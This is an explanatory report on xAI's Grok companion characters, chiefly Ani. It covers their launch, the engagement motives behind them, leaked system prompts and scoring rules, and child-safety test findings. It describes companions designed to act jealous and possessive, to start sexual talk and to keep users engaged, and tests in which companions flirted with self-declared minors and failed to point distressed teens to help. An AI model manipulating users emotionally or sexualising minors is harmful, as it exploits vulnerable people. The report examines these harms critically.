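# xAI's Grok companions and the dispute over flirtatious chatbots from leading AI labs

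## What xAI launched in July 2025, and why

In July 2025, Elon Musk's AI company xAI added animated, talking characters called "companions" to the app for its chatbot, Grok. The AI industry uses the term more broadly for any chatbot character designed for an ongoing personal relationship with the user. xAI's best-known companion is Ani, an anime-style young woman who flirts with the user and, on xAI's instructions, plays a jealous girlfriend. Her launch started an argument about whether a leading AI company should build such a character at all.

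Replika, a smaller company's app, had offered chatbots that act as friends or lovers for years. But *I tried Grok's new companion feature*, a review in Tom's Guide, noted that most of the larger AI companies had avoided the business because of its ethical problems. xAI was the exception, and it was a frontier lab, meaning a company that trains some of the world's most capable AI models. Musk founded it in March 2023 with eleven researchers and released the first Grok that November. In March 2025 xAI took over X, his social network, where Grok also answers users in public.

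SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026 at a valuation of $250 billion. The company was renamed SpaceXAI that July and SpaceX Super Intelligence in October, after President Trump told federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence". This report uses the name xAI throughout, as that was the company's name when it released the companions.

### The week before

xAI launched the companions days after Grok praised Adolf Hitler on X. Musk had been complaining that Grok's answers were too liberal, and on 4 July 2025 he announced that it had improved significantly. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Turns His AI Into a Flirty Anime Girlfriend* reports that in replies on 8 July, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and praised Hitler, at one point as a "misunderstood genius". According to Euronews (2025), Grok accused an account with a Jewish surname, in another reply, of celebrating the deaths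 of white children in Texas.

The trouble came at least partly from Grok's system prompt, the hidden text a developer gives a model before a conversation to tell it how to behave. xAI had added an instruction that encouraged politically incorrect answers, and it deleted the line the same day, as NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported. A few days later the company blamed a different set of instructions, which it had left out of the prompts it published. The software developer Simon Willison quoted one of them in a 12 July update on his blog: "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" (Willison, 2025). On either account, a few sentences of hidden text had changed how a leading model behaved in public. xAI also used a system prompt to give Ani her personality.

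On 9 July, the day after the Hitler posts, Musk and several xAI researchers presented Grok 4. They showed it solving an advanced mathematics problem and giving the Dodgers a 21.6% chance of winning the World Series. xAI reported that Grok 4 had the top score of any model on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025) described xAI as being in an accelerating race with OpenAI and Anthropic. On 14 July, the US Department of Defense announced a $200 million contract with xAI, and Musk announced the companions on X.

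Former employees say xAI was preparing staff for sexual material in the spring, well before the July scandal over the Hitler posts. That timing doesn't fit well with the idea that the companions were a distraction from the posts.

### The characters

Two characters were available on the first day. Ani has blonde pigtails, a short black dress, a lace choker and fishnet tights, and she dances and spins while jazz plays. Users can type or speak, and she answers aloud. When the Tom's Guide reviewer opened the app, Ani's first line ended by asking what was going on with "my favorite person". When he came back after a break, she complained that time moved slowly without him. He found the experience uncomfortable but thought Ani was one of the most impressive conversational avatars he had seen, with realistic voices and quick replies. He also noticed that if he ignored the flirting for long enough,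 she would discuss any subject, including whether to spend $5,000 on clown shoes. Ani also has an NSFW ("not safe for work") mode, a setting or stage in which a companion produces sexual content, and at launch this mode put her in lingerie.

The other was Rudi, a cartoon red panda in a hoodie who tells bedtime stories in a soft voice (early reports often spell the name Rudy). A switch turns him into Bad Rudi, who swears at users, makes crude jokes and tries to recruit them into a gang to cause chaos. xAI toned this version down after complaints. The gentle Rudi was the default, according to The Independent's *Musk's AI launches two animated 'companions'*, and users had to opt in to companions through the app's settings.

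A male character followed within about two weeks. At launch, the app had listed one named Chad as "coming soon", along with a second, unnamed woman (Engadget, *Grok's AI chatbot now includes companions for you to 'romance'*, 2025). Musk then asked the public for a better name, writing "What should we name our male @Grok companion?" (BANG Premier, *Elon Musk is launching new AI anime companion inspired by Edward Cullen*). He said the personality drew on Edward Cullen, the vampire of *Twilight*, and Christian Grey of *Fifty Shades of Grey*. Bedigan (2025) dates the request to Wednesday 16 July, while Gizmodo's *Elon Unveils New Grok AI 'Companion' That Looks Uncomfortably Familiar* dates Musk's post of the picture to the day before. Musk settled on Valentine, after the hero of Robert Heinlein's novel *Stranger in a Strange Land*, which is also where the word "grok" comes from.

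By 29 July, Tech Dev Notes (2025), which tracks unreleased app features, had posted video of Valentine dancing and spinning in the iPhone app, with a level counter at the side of the screen and new outfits to unlock at higher levels. Mika, another female character, came later. By February 2026 there were five companions, counting Rudi and Bad Rudi separately.

### Who could use them, and at what price

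Early reports of the price ranged from nothing to $300 a month. Musk addressed his announcement to subscribers of SuperGrok, the app's paid tier, so Engadget said the feature was for paying customers. SuperGrok cost $30 a month, according to both Gizmodo and Willison. *Elon Musk's latest foray into AI is a girlfriend simulator*, from the Canadian site MobileSyrup, gives a price of $40, which is probably the same subscription in Canadian dollars.

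The $300 figure, which Soap Central's *What is Companion mode?* attributes to the entertainment site Dexerto, looks like a mix-up between SuperGrok and SuperGrok Heavy. It is the price of SuperGrok Heavy, a tier xAI had introduced five days earlier to sell a more powerful version of Grok 4. Musk addressed his post to SuperGrok subscribers in general.

xAI announced the companions as a perk for subscribers, but in practice anyone with an iPhone could try them without paying the $30. The Verge's reporter talked to both characters on launch day with a free account (Boorghani, *Elon Musk's AI bot adds a ridiculous anime companion with 'NSFW' mode*). Tom's Guide listed the companions as free on the iPhone app, and The Independent described them as open to all Grok users. Free access matters to the later dispute about children because a subscription would at least have required a means of payment.

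The paywall seems to have become stricter afterwards. By November 2025, the Russian technology site Ferra.ru was describing Ani as available by subscription (*Илон Маск потребовал у сотрудниц xAI внешность и голос*, 2025), and a reviewer who paid for SuperGrok in January 2026 reported that "full access" to her cost $30 a month.

### Musk as promoter

Musk often advertised the companions himself. "Cool feature just dropped for @SuperGrok subscribers," he wrote on 14 July, and told people where to find it in the settings. NDTV's *This Will Sell* quotes another of his posts, "This is pretty cool". He called the release a "soft launch", meant to "make sure things are stable and working well", and promised that within days the companions would be easier to turn on. Grok's official account also posted suggestions such as "Talk to Ani in Japanese!"

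Olson's column of 18 July, *'Oh, Ani!'* (2025), described Musk spending the early hours of Wednesday promoting Ani on X and pointing to Grok's rise in app-store rankings around the world. Musk also posted "Customizable companions coming" that week, but seven months later users still could not make their own companions.

Ani imitates a Japanese style, and the Japanese market responded quickly. DogeDesigner, an X account that regularly promotes Musk's products, announced that Grok had become the top productivity app in Japan's App Store. *AI #125*, the blogger thezvi's newsletter for that week, repeated the claim and noted that xAI was advertising for a "Waifu Engineer". *Waifu*, from the English "wife", is fan slang for a fictional woman to whom someone is romantically attached, so xAI was openly hiring people to build more such characters.

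The ranking is weaker evidence than the advertisement. It covers one category in one country, and some of the downloads may have been unrelated to Ani because Grok 4 had come out only days before.

### The business motive

The fullest account of why xAI wanted such a product is *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a February 2026 Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin. It draws on documents and interviews with more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI. Musk left his government post at DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, in May 2025 and became a constant presence at xAI, sometimes sleeping in the building. Grok then ranked dozens of places below ChatGPT among Apple's free apps. Two people told the reporters that in meeting after meeting Musk championed a new metric, "user active seconds", which measures how long people spend conversing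 with Grok.

A measure of that kind shapes what a company builds, because a chatbot that answers a question correctly in twenty seconds scores worse than one that keeps the user chatting for an hour. A character that says it misses users when they leave could plausibly keep them chatting that long. xAI released Ani weeks after Musk's return. The companions' system prompts, which the Post obtained and verified, told the model to hold the user's attention.

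No published document shows that Musk ordered Ani as a way to raise the metric, and xAI did not answer the Post's questions. The reporting establishes that the metric, the instructions and the release all came within the same few months, as part of the same push for users.

Other changes inside the company fit that push. Shortly before Musk left government, xAI asked the staff who label and correct Grok's answers to sign a waiver acknowledging that they would encounter "sensitive, violent, sexual and/or other offensive or disturbing content". In a note, human resources told the same team to ask job candidates whether they were comfortable with explicit material. xAI had previously advised people on several teams to skip sexual content so that the model would not learn to produce it. By the summer that had changed, and one employee who worked on audio said the team regularly trained Grok on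 sexually explicit conversations. For most of 2025, xAI's team responsible for preventing major harms had two or three people, while OpenAI and other rivals had dozens.

According to a November 2025 Wall Street Journal report summarised by Ferra.ru, Musk personally oversaw Ani's creation, and xAI required employees to provide recordings of their faces and voices as training material, with perpetual rights for commercial use. When some of the women objected, the company told them that taking part in the project, named "Skippy", was a condition of the job.

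thezvi offered a simpler explanation alongside money and attention, which was that Musk wanted anime companions because he thinks they're neat. The two motives don't exclude each other, and his posts that July make the second easy to believe.

Grok's share of daily US chatbot-app users rose from 1.6% in January 2025 to 15.2% a year later, according to figures from the analytics firm Apptopia published in *Grok Is Gaining on ChatGPT and Gemini* (Kantrowitz, 2026). Men made up 82% of Grok's weekly users, compared with about half of ChatGPT's. Kantrowitz counts the anime companion among the features xAI built to attract men.

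Ani's share of the growth is unknown. The growth is measured from the month the standalone app reached most of the world, so a low starting figure was inevitable, and two major Grok models came out during the year. The last increase, from 12.0% to 15.2%, coincided with a scandal in which Grok produced sexualised images of real women and of children.

In June 2026, the technology publication The Information reported an estimate from two former xAI employees that sexual uses made up "well over half" of Grok's traffic, according to the summary in *The Most Popular Grok Feature Is, Apparently, Exactly What You Think* (Bell, 2026). The estimate covers pornographic images and videos as well as adult role-play, according to Herald Business, so it does not measure use of the companions.

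Grok's sexual traffic may reveal very little about the companions, because picture requests alone could account for most of it. SpaceX disclosed before its stock-market listing that xAI's models were generating 10 billion images and 2 billion videos a month in early 2026. Some users were also sending pornographic requests to Grok's coding model because it was cheaper. According to the same report, some engineers quit after xAI assigned them to work on the companion Ani instead of technical work.

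### What xAI offers now

The companions were still available after the scandals of their first year. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews technology for families, still listed them among Grok's features in its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), last updated on 22 January. They ran only on iPhones then. xAI brought them to Android in March 2026, according to AI Companion Blog's *Grok Companion Mode 2026 Update* (2026), whose anonymous reviewer tried them on a Pixel and a Samsung phone.

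In a separate 90-day test of Ani, AI Companion Blog (2026) likewise lists her on both systems. The source is unreliable in places, as it wrongly calls Rudi a raccoon, but a reviewer who had the phones is probably right about which ones work. Firm evidence for the second half of 2026 is scarcer. There is no sign that xAI has withdrawn Ani, but no recent first-hand report confirms that she is still in the app this December.

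The company's newer products are aimed more at office work. In August 2026 it released the first version of Grok Bot, a set of AI "teammates" that share a computer in the cloud and sign in to a customer's apps and websites. Grok 4.7, its latest model, followed in September. In October Musk said that Grok Bot would also use outside models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and that the rule was "whatever is most likely to give you the best outcome" (Constantin, 2026, *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk*).

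## How Ani is made to act like a jealous girlfriend

Ani's jealousy comes from her system prompt, which describes who she is and how she feels about the user, and the model generates her lines to fit that description. In August 2025, 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported that xAI's website was exposing the prompts for Ani and several other personas, including a therapist and a conspiracy theorist. Siddiqui and colleagues later obtained Ani's prompt from the source code of Grok.com and verified it.

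Longer copies of the prompt have circulated online. The most detailed, *Grok Companion Extracted Params*, is by cyoungberg, a user of the code-sharing site GitHub, and also covers the app's settings. Another, *xAI Ani System Prompt*, has the prompt's blanks filled in, roughly as the model would receive it during a conversation. Both contain the sentences about jealousy that the Post verified. The rules for the affection score appear only in cyoungberg's file, so they are less certain, though details from other sources fit them. That file lists Ani, Rudi and Bad Rudi but not Valentine, so it probably dates from the first weeks after launch, and xAI may have changed the rules since.

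### The written character

The prompt opens with a harmless biography. Ani is 22 and grew up in a "tiny, forgettable town" with a small dog named Dominus. She dresses like a goth but is secretly a bit of a nerd, likes indie music and quiet nights, and gives cute things grand mythological names. xAI also banned words including "vibe" and "digital realm", presumably because they sound like a chatbot. It instructs her to "be human" and reveal her life story gradually so that she feels real.

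A later part of the prompt describes Ani as the user's "CRAZY IN LOVE girlfriend" in a committed, codependent relationship. "Codependent" usually describes an unhealthy bond in which partners rely on each other too much. Ani expects "UNDIVIDED ADORATION", is "EXTREMELY JEALOUS" and possessive, and shouts expletives when she feels jealous. xAI put a note above this passage, and above several others, telling the model not to mention the contents unless asked.

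The instructions are not very consistent. Ani is supposed to talk as if she and the user had just met, according to one line, but another makes her his devoted girlfriend. If someone is rude, she should turn "cold and distant" according to one passage and shout expletives according to another. Near the end, xAI tells the model to "talk like a loving girlfriend" and not like an assistant. The filled-in copy then continues with what look like Grok's general voice instructions, which call for "a concise, voice-based AI assistant". The model has to reconcile these instructions as it writes, so Ani may behave noticeably differently with different users.

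Two instructions near the end matter more than the biography. Ani is told to be sexually explicit and "initiate most of the time", so users don't have to ask for sexual talk to get it. She is also told to avoid asking whether they are comfortable with a topic, because xAI considered such questions unnatural, and this takes away an easy chance to decline.

The prompts that Siddiqui and colleagues obtained for other companions are more direct than Ani's about keeping users talking. One calls for a connection that leaves users "wanting more right now", and another lists a fun question or a random story as things to try "if the convo stalls".

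### The voice and the body

Ani's replies have to work as speech, so the filled-in prompt calls for sentences short enough to say in one breath, numbers spelled out as words, and sound cues in square brackets. She may giggle, but the model must not write the word "giggle". If the user sends only an ellipsis, she continues her last answer.

A separate request to a model controls Ani's body. According to cyoungberg's file, the model checks the conversation to see whether the user has asked for a movement or an emotion and, if so, calls a function in the app that plays the animation. Ani can turn around with her hands up, come closer, spin, dance, jump, produce a heartbeat, and dress or undress. She can also display curiosity, shyness, excitement, love, stress, sadness and frustration. Jealousy isn't on the list, so the model has to convey it mostly through words and tone.

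Another request checks whether Ani and the user have agreed to go somewhere. If they have, it writes one description for an image generator, which creates a new background with flat ground for Ani to stand on, and another for matching ambient music. The app also has buttons for requests such as a trip to a jazz bar, an air kiss or a quiz.

Some lines that seem spontaneous are scripted. xAI wrote a greeting in which Ani calls a returning user "just the person I was hoping to see". The app is also supposed to tell the model the time of day, but that line is blank in the filled-in copy. This may be why Ani kept telling the Tom's Guide reviewer that it was 2 am when it was 9 am.

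### The affection score

After each exchange, another request asks a model to grade how the user treated Ani. xAI's settings call the result a "romance meter", and it runs from 0 to 100. The grader gets a description of Ani, the conversation so far and a price list for different kinds of attention. The prices change as the relationship advances:

| What the user does | Early stage | Middle stage | Intimate stage |
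|---|---|---|---|
| Greets her | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shows kind, creative curiosity about her | +3 to +6 | +4 to +7 | +3 to +4 |
| Opens up about his own life | +1 to +3 | +2 to +4 | +1 to +2 |
| Makes a light romantic comment | +5 to +10 | +6 to +12 | +2 to +4 |
| Makes a sexual compliment | no set reward | no set reward | +5 to +10 |
| Is rude or obnoxious | −3 to −8 | −4 to −10 | −5 to −10 |
| Is "inappropriate" for the stage | −5 to −10 | −8 to −14 | no set penalty |

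Romantic remarks earn more points than friendly ones in the first two stages. A user who talks about his hardships early on earns at most 3 points, while a sincere romantic remark can earn 10. Once the relationship is intimate, a light romantic comment earns no more than friendly curiosity, and sexual compliments earn the most. In the middle stage, users also earn points for jokes and lose up to 3 for repetition.

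Ani's voice changes with the score. Below 6 she sounds "a bit downhearted". From 6 to 35 she is happy and curious, then soft and light-hearted up to 60, velvety up to 75, and openly sexy above that. *xAI Ani System Prompt* unintentionally supports this. Its English text has the voice instruction for the 6-to-35 range, while its Chinese translation has the one for the next range, so whoever copied them probably did so at two different scores.

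If the middle-stage point values apply all the way up to 76, a user who earned the maximum for a romantic comment every time would go from zero to the top range in seven messages. Real users would take longer because the grader is supposed to judge sincerity.

A user who reaches level 3, which takes 200 experience points, gets a button marked "Hot" for asking Ani to change her clothes. The affection score stops at 100, so experience points must be counted separately, but it's unclear how the two relate. Common Sense Media found in its tests that talking to a companion and doing things the character "likes" both raised the relationship level.

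When Ani launched, MediaPost's *xAI's Chatbot 'Companions' Raise Safety, Moderation Concerns* described her as becoming sexually explicit as the user builds a relationship with her. The copied prompts suggest that this was only partly true. The English copy comes from a user whose score was in the second-lowest range, and it already tells Ani to act as a devoted girlfriend and initiate sexual talk. In that version, a higher score unlocked a different voice and new clothes.

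### One exchange, step by step

In a hypothetical example based on those settings, a user with a score of 30 tells Ani that he's had a rotten day and that hearing her voice is the best part of it. The app sends the model her character description, what she is wearing, whether music is playing, and the instruction to sound happy and curious. The model writes a short, affectionate reply, and the app speaks it aloud. The grader classifies his remark as a light romantic comment and awards 8 points, raising his score to 38. Ani's next reply is in the softer voice.

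He then asks her to spin. The request that handles movements calls the spin function, and she turns around on screen. His score stays at 38 because the grader is instructed to ignore requests for actions.

Now he mentions that he's having dinner with a woman from work. The system prompt calls for jealousy, so Ani may swear at him or demand to know who the woman is. No scoring rule covers dinner with a colleague, so he probably loses no points for mentioning it. But if he snaps back at Ani, the grader may count that as rudeness and deduct between 4 and 10 points. Any deduction in that range would put him back in the lower range of scores. The rules don't penalize Ani for her outburst, so the user can lose points over an argument that xAI instructed her to start.

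### Bringing the user back

Ani also reaches users who have closed the app. Common Sense Media's testers found that companions sent push notifications inviting them to continue conversations, including sexual scenarios. Users could unlock clothing by keeping up "streaks", which reward people for coming back regularly and are common in social media and mobile games.

xAI didn't invent these methods. Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Games with My Heart*, examined five popular companion apps: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. They looked for "dark patterns", meaning interface designs that steer users in ways that benefit the company at the users' expense. All five apps had substantial dark patterns aimed at making money or increasing use, and levels and other game features were common.

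Nomi, one of the five most popular companion apps, offers one-to-one relationships, voice calls and role-play without games, levels or shops. A company can evidently sell an artificial partner without scoring how the customer treats her. xAI chose to score how users treat Ani while Musk was pressing staff to raise "user active seconds".

### Training the voice and the face

In 2025, xAI stopped telling staff to skip sexual material. This mattered because a prompt can only draw on what a model has learned to do. One former manager told Siddiqui and colleagues that the team then began receiving a stream of sexually charged audio while training Grok to take part in such conversations. The audio included lewd conversations that people in Teslas had held with the car's chatbot and other users' sexual exchanges with Grok. Another employee, who worked on audio recognition, said the recordings sometimes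 depicted sexual violence. These accounts concern Grok's training in general, and none ties a particular recording to Ani, but they help explain how Grok came to follow the instructions in Ani's prompt so readily.

xAI's own staff supplied material too. Project Skippy, the effort to record their faces and voices, began in April 2025, and more than 200 people took part, according to Mezha's *xAI Mask trained Grok on employees' faces*, which summarised a Business Insider report. They recorded conversations of 15 to 30 minutes in which one person played a virtual assistant and the other played the user. The stated aim was to help Grok learn what a face is and interpret human emotions. Dozens of employees raised concerns.

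A week after the launch, Belanger (2025) noted in *xAI workers balked over training request to help “give Grok a face”* that the leaked documents didn't settle whether any of this went into Ani. A stronger link emerged in November in a Wall Street Journal report. According to MediaPost's *Musk Reportedly Used Employees' Biometric Data To Train xAI Companion*, the Journal reported that company lawyer Lily Lim had told staff at an April meeting that xAI was developing avatars for users to talk to. She said it needed employees' biometric data to teach the chatbots how to act and appear human in conversation.

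The Hans India's *Elon Musk's xAI Faces Backlash Over Biometric Data Use* reported that the release form also let xAI transfer its rights to the recordings to others. Employees told the Journal that they felt "compelled" to agree. A headline in Particle.news' news digest *xAI Forced Staff to Surrender Biometric Data to Train 'Ani'* says the company denies forcing anyone. That denial is hard to reconcile with xAI telling staff that taking part was a condition of the job.

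Based on the lawyer's statement, xAI probably collected the recordings with characters like Ani in mind, but it's unclear how much the recordings contributed. Ani has a cartoon face, so they may have been more useful for the timing of her expressions and speech than for her appearance.

### Acted jealousy and trained-in jealousy

An AI system may display humanlike drives, such as jealousy or a wish to keep someone close, because its instructions call for them. In that case, the behaviour should stop when the developer deletes the instructions. Training could also give a model a lasting tendency to display such drives under many different prompts, including ones that never mention them.

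Ani's jealousy seems to be a role the model is playing. xAI specified it in capital letters in a settings file, and different text in the same file produces characters as unlike her as the gentle Rudi and the foul-mouthed Bad Rudi. Ani also stopped flirting with the Tom's Guide reviewer after he ignored it for long enough and distracted her with Teletubbies. A model with a strong motive to win him over might have been harder to distract.

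That evidence is indirect. A direct test would remove the jealousy instructions from Ani's prompt and check whether any possessiveness remained, but nobody has published one. Training on sexual conversations did change the model itself, but a model can learn to play a lover without becoming possessive. Rewarding a model in training for long conversations would be more worrying, because it might learn to cling to users without being told to. No published report shows that xAI did this, or that Ani's underlying model has a lasting motive of its own.

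xAI could remove an acted drive within hours by editing a paragraph of the prompt, but removing one that was trained in might require retraining the model.

The difference may matter little to the user, who hears the same hurt voice in both cases and can't see what produced it. Rauh and colleagues review research that links humanlike design to attachment and to greater influence over what people do, and those effects depend on how the chatbot comes across. *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (2026), an interview study, found that many people with AI partners credited them with agency and sometimes felt that the partner had shaped or even started their decisions. In one case, people felt guilty for posting intimate details of the relationship online without the AI's consent, so they confessed to the chatbot and agreed not to do it again. They changed their behaviour to spare the chatbot's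 feelings, although no one had established that it had any. The interviews can't show how common such guilt is.

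## What child-safety groups found, and how xAI and lawmakers responded

Many of the early complaints about Ani were about children. In July 2025, the barriers between children and Ani were the app's age rating, a question about the user's age, the setting that turned companions on, and a child-safety mode, but none of these verified the user's age.

### The four barriers

The app's age rating allowed teenagers to use it. *AI Companion Piece*, by thezvi, quotes an early user who complained at launch that Apple's App Store rated the app 12+. By winter the rating was 13+ in Apple's store and T for Teen in Google's. Apple replaced its 12+ category with a 13+ one in 2025, so the change probably doesn't reflect new caution at xAI.

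xAI's terms of service set a minimum age of 13 and require a parent's permission up to 17. They also warn that the service may contain "sexual situations". A 13-year-old with permission was therefore an intended customer of an app that included Ani, and Common Sense Media found no meaningful mechanism for enforcing either age rule.

The iPhone app asked users their age and accepted whatever they entered, while the website didn't ask. Common Sense Media says anyone could use the adult companions on the website, although other accounts from the time say they were only in the iPhone app. When the group's testers mentioned classes, parents and being underage, Grok didn't change how it responded. It occasionally asked whether the user was 18, but accepted a yes without further checks.

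The opt-in setting might have kept a child from encountering Ani by accident, but anyone could switch it on, including a child who had heard about her.

### Did the child setting work?

The child-safety mode was the barrier most likely to stop a child who gave their real age, but accounts conflict on whether it worked.

LBC, a British talk-radio station, ran the most detailed early test after Britain began requiring age checks for adult content in summer 2025. Henrys reports in *'I'm feeling spicy'* that the app blocked users whose stated birth year made them too young, and that turning on the child-safety option made Ani unavailable. The tester then gave an adult birth year but told Ani that the user was 12. Ani continued the relationship and kept flirting. She declined a direct request for sex. At one point she said her guidelines didn't allow the conversation, then reset, but the tester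 could keep talking to her afterwards.

Near Cyan, the early user who complained about the 12+ rating, reported that the companion still became fully sexual with the age set to 12. The Christian Post's *NCOSE demands Elon Musk's X remove Grok's 'pornified' AI companion* quotes another early user, who could still reach Ani in Kids Mode with the NSFW function turned off. Ani stopped that user when the conversation turned to anyone being underage, but the user warned that the limits weren't foolproof.

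| Account | Age or setting | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Near Cyan, in thezvi | Age set to 12 | Companion became sexual |
| X user, in The Christian Post | Kids Mode on, NSFW off | Ani available, with some refusals |
| Henrys | Child-safety option on | Ani unavailable |
| Henrys | Adult birth year, user says they are 12 | Ani flirted but refused sex |
| Common Sense Media | Account with a stated age under 18 | Only the gentle Rudi available |

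These reports may all be accurate. xAI was changing the app quickly that summer, and the age field, Kids Mode and the child-safety option may not have been the same setting. The two users were also describing single experiences in social media posts, while LBC described what it did. Most likely, the child setting did not fully work at first and xAI then tightened it. If so, the main remaining gap was that a child could claim to be an adult, and Ani would keep talking even after the child admitted being underage.

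### The longer tests

The National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE), an American group that campaigns against pornography and sexual abuse, called for Ani's removal within days of the launch. NCOSE's *X’s Track Record of Perpetuating Sexual Exploitation* (2025) reports that Ani described herself as a child and eroticised violence when the group tested her.

NCOSE called this "minimal testing". It didn't say how many conversations it held or what settings it used, and its statement includes no transcript, so it's hard to tell how far the tester led Ani. That matters because the circulated copies of her prompt contain no instruction to act younger than 22. Still, a company that sells sexual conversation should expect some users to push in this direction and make sure the model refuses, which, by NCOSE's account, xAI failed to do.

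Common Sense Media tested Grok far more extensively. Between November 2025 and 22 January 2026, its testers used accounts representing 13- to 17-year-olds on the iPhone app, the website and Grok's account on X. They tried free and paid plans, and every kind of feature with Kids Mode on and off. In the app, some accounts gave a teenage age and others falsely gave an adult one.

Entering a false adult age gave teenagers access to everything. Those who gave their real age got the ordinary chat, a story mode, a trivia game and one companion, a gentle version of Rudi that xAI calls Good Rudi. In long conversations, Good Rudi began answering in the adult companions' voices and producing sexual content, even with Kids Mode on.

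Long conversations can weaken a system prompt's effect on a model, which may be why Good Rudi slipped into other characters' voices. If so, Good Rudi was never a separate, safer system for children.

The testers also found that companions acted possessively and compared themselves with the user's real friends. When testers using teen accounts shared troubling feelings, the companions offered more companionship but didn't suggest contacting a parent, counsellor or crisis line. One agreed to talk all night. These failures might harm a lonely 14-year-old more than an explicit sentence would, and an age check wouldn't fix them for teenagers the app knowingly admits.

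Common Sense Media rated the risk "unacceptable", its lowest grade. In the group's January summary (Common Sense Media, 2026), Robbie Torney, who heads its AI assessments, called Grok "among the worst we've seen". He was judging the whole product, including its image generator, not just the companions.

The assessment has limits, some of which it states. It describes Grok as of mid-January 2026, and the testing may have missed some harmful answers. The testers didn't try sophisticated ways around safeguards, which makes the findings more relevant to ordinary teenagers. But the assessment doesn't give the number of conversations or how long Good Rudi took to fail, so it shows that the failure could happen but not how often.

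A second test suggests that xAI hadn't fixed the problem by spring 2026. In April, NCOSE (2026) reported that one of its researchers had obtained a sexually explicit story from Good Rudi. The character began with an innocent children's story and turned explicit only after "some prompting". The test involved one researcher and one story, and a child who wasn't looking for such material might never see it. NCOSE also found that users still reported their own birth year and could easily change it.

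### How many teenagers might be affected

No published figures show how many minors have used Ani. The closest evidence is a nationally representative Common Sense Media survey of 1,060 American teenagers aged 13 to 17, in which 72% had tried AI companions and 52% used them at least a few times a month. About 8% named romantic or flirtatious interaction as a use, which thezvi found surprisingly low.

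The survey was conducted in April and May 2025, before Ani existed, so it can't show what happened once a well-known app began offering a flirtatious character. Teenagers may also be shy about admitting to this use. Even so, the 72% figure is a poor estimate of how many are in relationships like the one Ani offers. The 8% figure is closer, and would still mean more than a million of the roughly 21 million Americans in that age group.

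### Two different complaints

A strict age check would answer critics who object that children can access Ani, but not those who object to her existing at all.

Common Sense Media recommends that nobody under 18 use AI companions. It also criticises the notifications and rewards that bring users back, but its conclusion is about teenagers. The British government took the same position, telling LBC that adults may choose to talk to an "online girlfriend" but that no child should have access to an erotic chatbot.

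NCOSE objects to the companions out of concern for both children and adults. In July 2025 it argued that Ani encourages men to feel entitled to sex and objectifies women and girls, an objection that applies whatever the user's age. *X Must Add Stringent Age Verification* (2025), published that October, calls for age checks but also describes sexualised chatbots as "damaging to adults" and warns of dependence and psychosis. NCOSE's small tests of Ani and Good Rudi provide evidence of what the characters will say, but they can't establish what happens to adults who use them for months.

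### What xAI has said

xAI has said very little about children and the companions. It didn't answer LBC or the New York Times, and X didn't answer The Christian Post. Days after releasing Ani, Musk announced plans for "Baby Grok", an app of child-friendly content. NCOSE told the company to drop the idea, arguing that it had no record of putting child safety first. Six months later, Common Sense Media listed the ways to use Grok as the main app, the website and X, with no separate children's app among them.

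The scandal over Grok's sexualised images of real people then overtook the complaint about companions, and regulators in several countries opened investigations.

xAI's fullest statement on child safety came in a letter of 22 April 2026 to Senator Charles Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee. In it Fernández (2026), the company's head of government affairs for the Americas, declared "zero tolerance for child sexual exploitation". He wrote that xAI had sent over 135,000 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such cases, in 2025, and over 127,000 more in less than four months of 2026. After the centre said that xAI's reports lacked useful details, the company resubmitted those on 28,255 users.

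That is about three times the previous year's pace. The increase could mean that xAI had become better at catching abuse, that there was more abuse, or both. The reports concern users who exploit children, which is a different problem from a child talking to Ani. The letter doesn't mention companions, Kids Mode or age checks. Grassley may not have asked about them, but xAI had given no public answer to the test results.

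### What governments have done

Britain's Online Safety Act already requires services carrying pornography to check users' ages, and LBC found that Grok had added no such check. But the government's statement referred to "in-scope AI chatbots", and the Act may not cover Grok's companions. Parliament wrote it mainly for social networks, search engines and pornography sites, so it is less clear that it applies to a private conversation with an animated character than to a pornographic video.

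The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025 and ordered seven companies, including xAI, to explain how they test for harm to children and enforce age limits. The inquiry uses the FTC's power to study industries, so it can't itself lead to a fine. Such studies are slow. One on social media companies began in December 2020 and led to a report in September 2024. In September 2026, CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reported a separate FTC investigation.

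California went further with SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also take reasonable steps against sexually explicit images and remind the user every three hours to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue. The law's weak point is that a company can argue it didn't know a user was a minor if it never asked for the user's age or accepted a false one.

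Other states have moved towards outright bans for minors. New York's legislature passed a bill in June 2026 that would prohibit companies from offering companion chatbots to anyone under 18, with fines of up to $25,000 per violation, according to Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026). The bill still needed the governor's approval. Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists nearly 126 chatbot bills across 37 states this year.

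The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, is the federal proposal closest to the complaint about Ani. It would ban AI companions for minors and make companies criminally liable if their chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors. Adults could still use companions, so the bill addresses the first complaint but not NCOSE's second. K-12 Dive reports that everyone who uses an AI chatbot would have to verify their age, so typing in a birth year would presumably no longer be enough. It also reports that penalties would run to $100,000 per offence.

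That last requirement is also the bill's main drawback, because an adult who wants help with a spreadsheet would have to prove their age too. Civil liberties and privacy groups consider the bill's language too broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*. Writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, Ambrose (2026) argues in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* that age verification and blanket bans failed on social media and will fail for chatbots. She prefers parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms.

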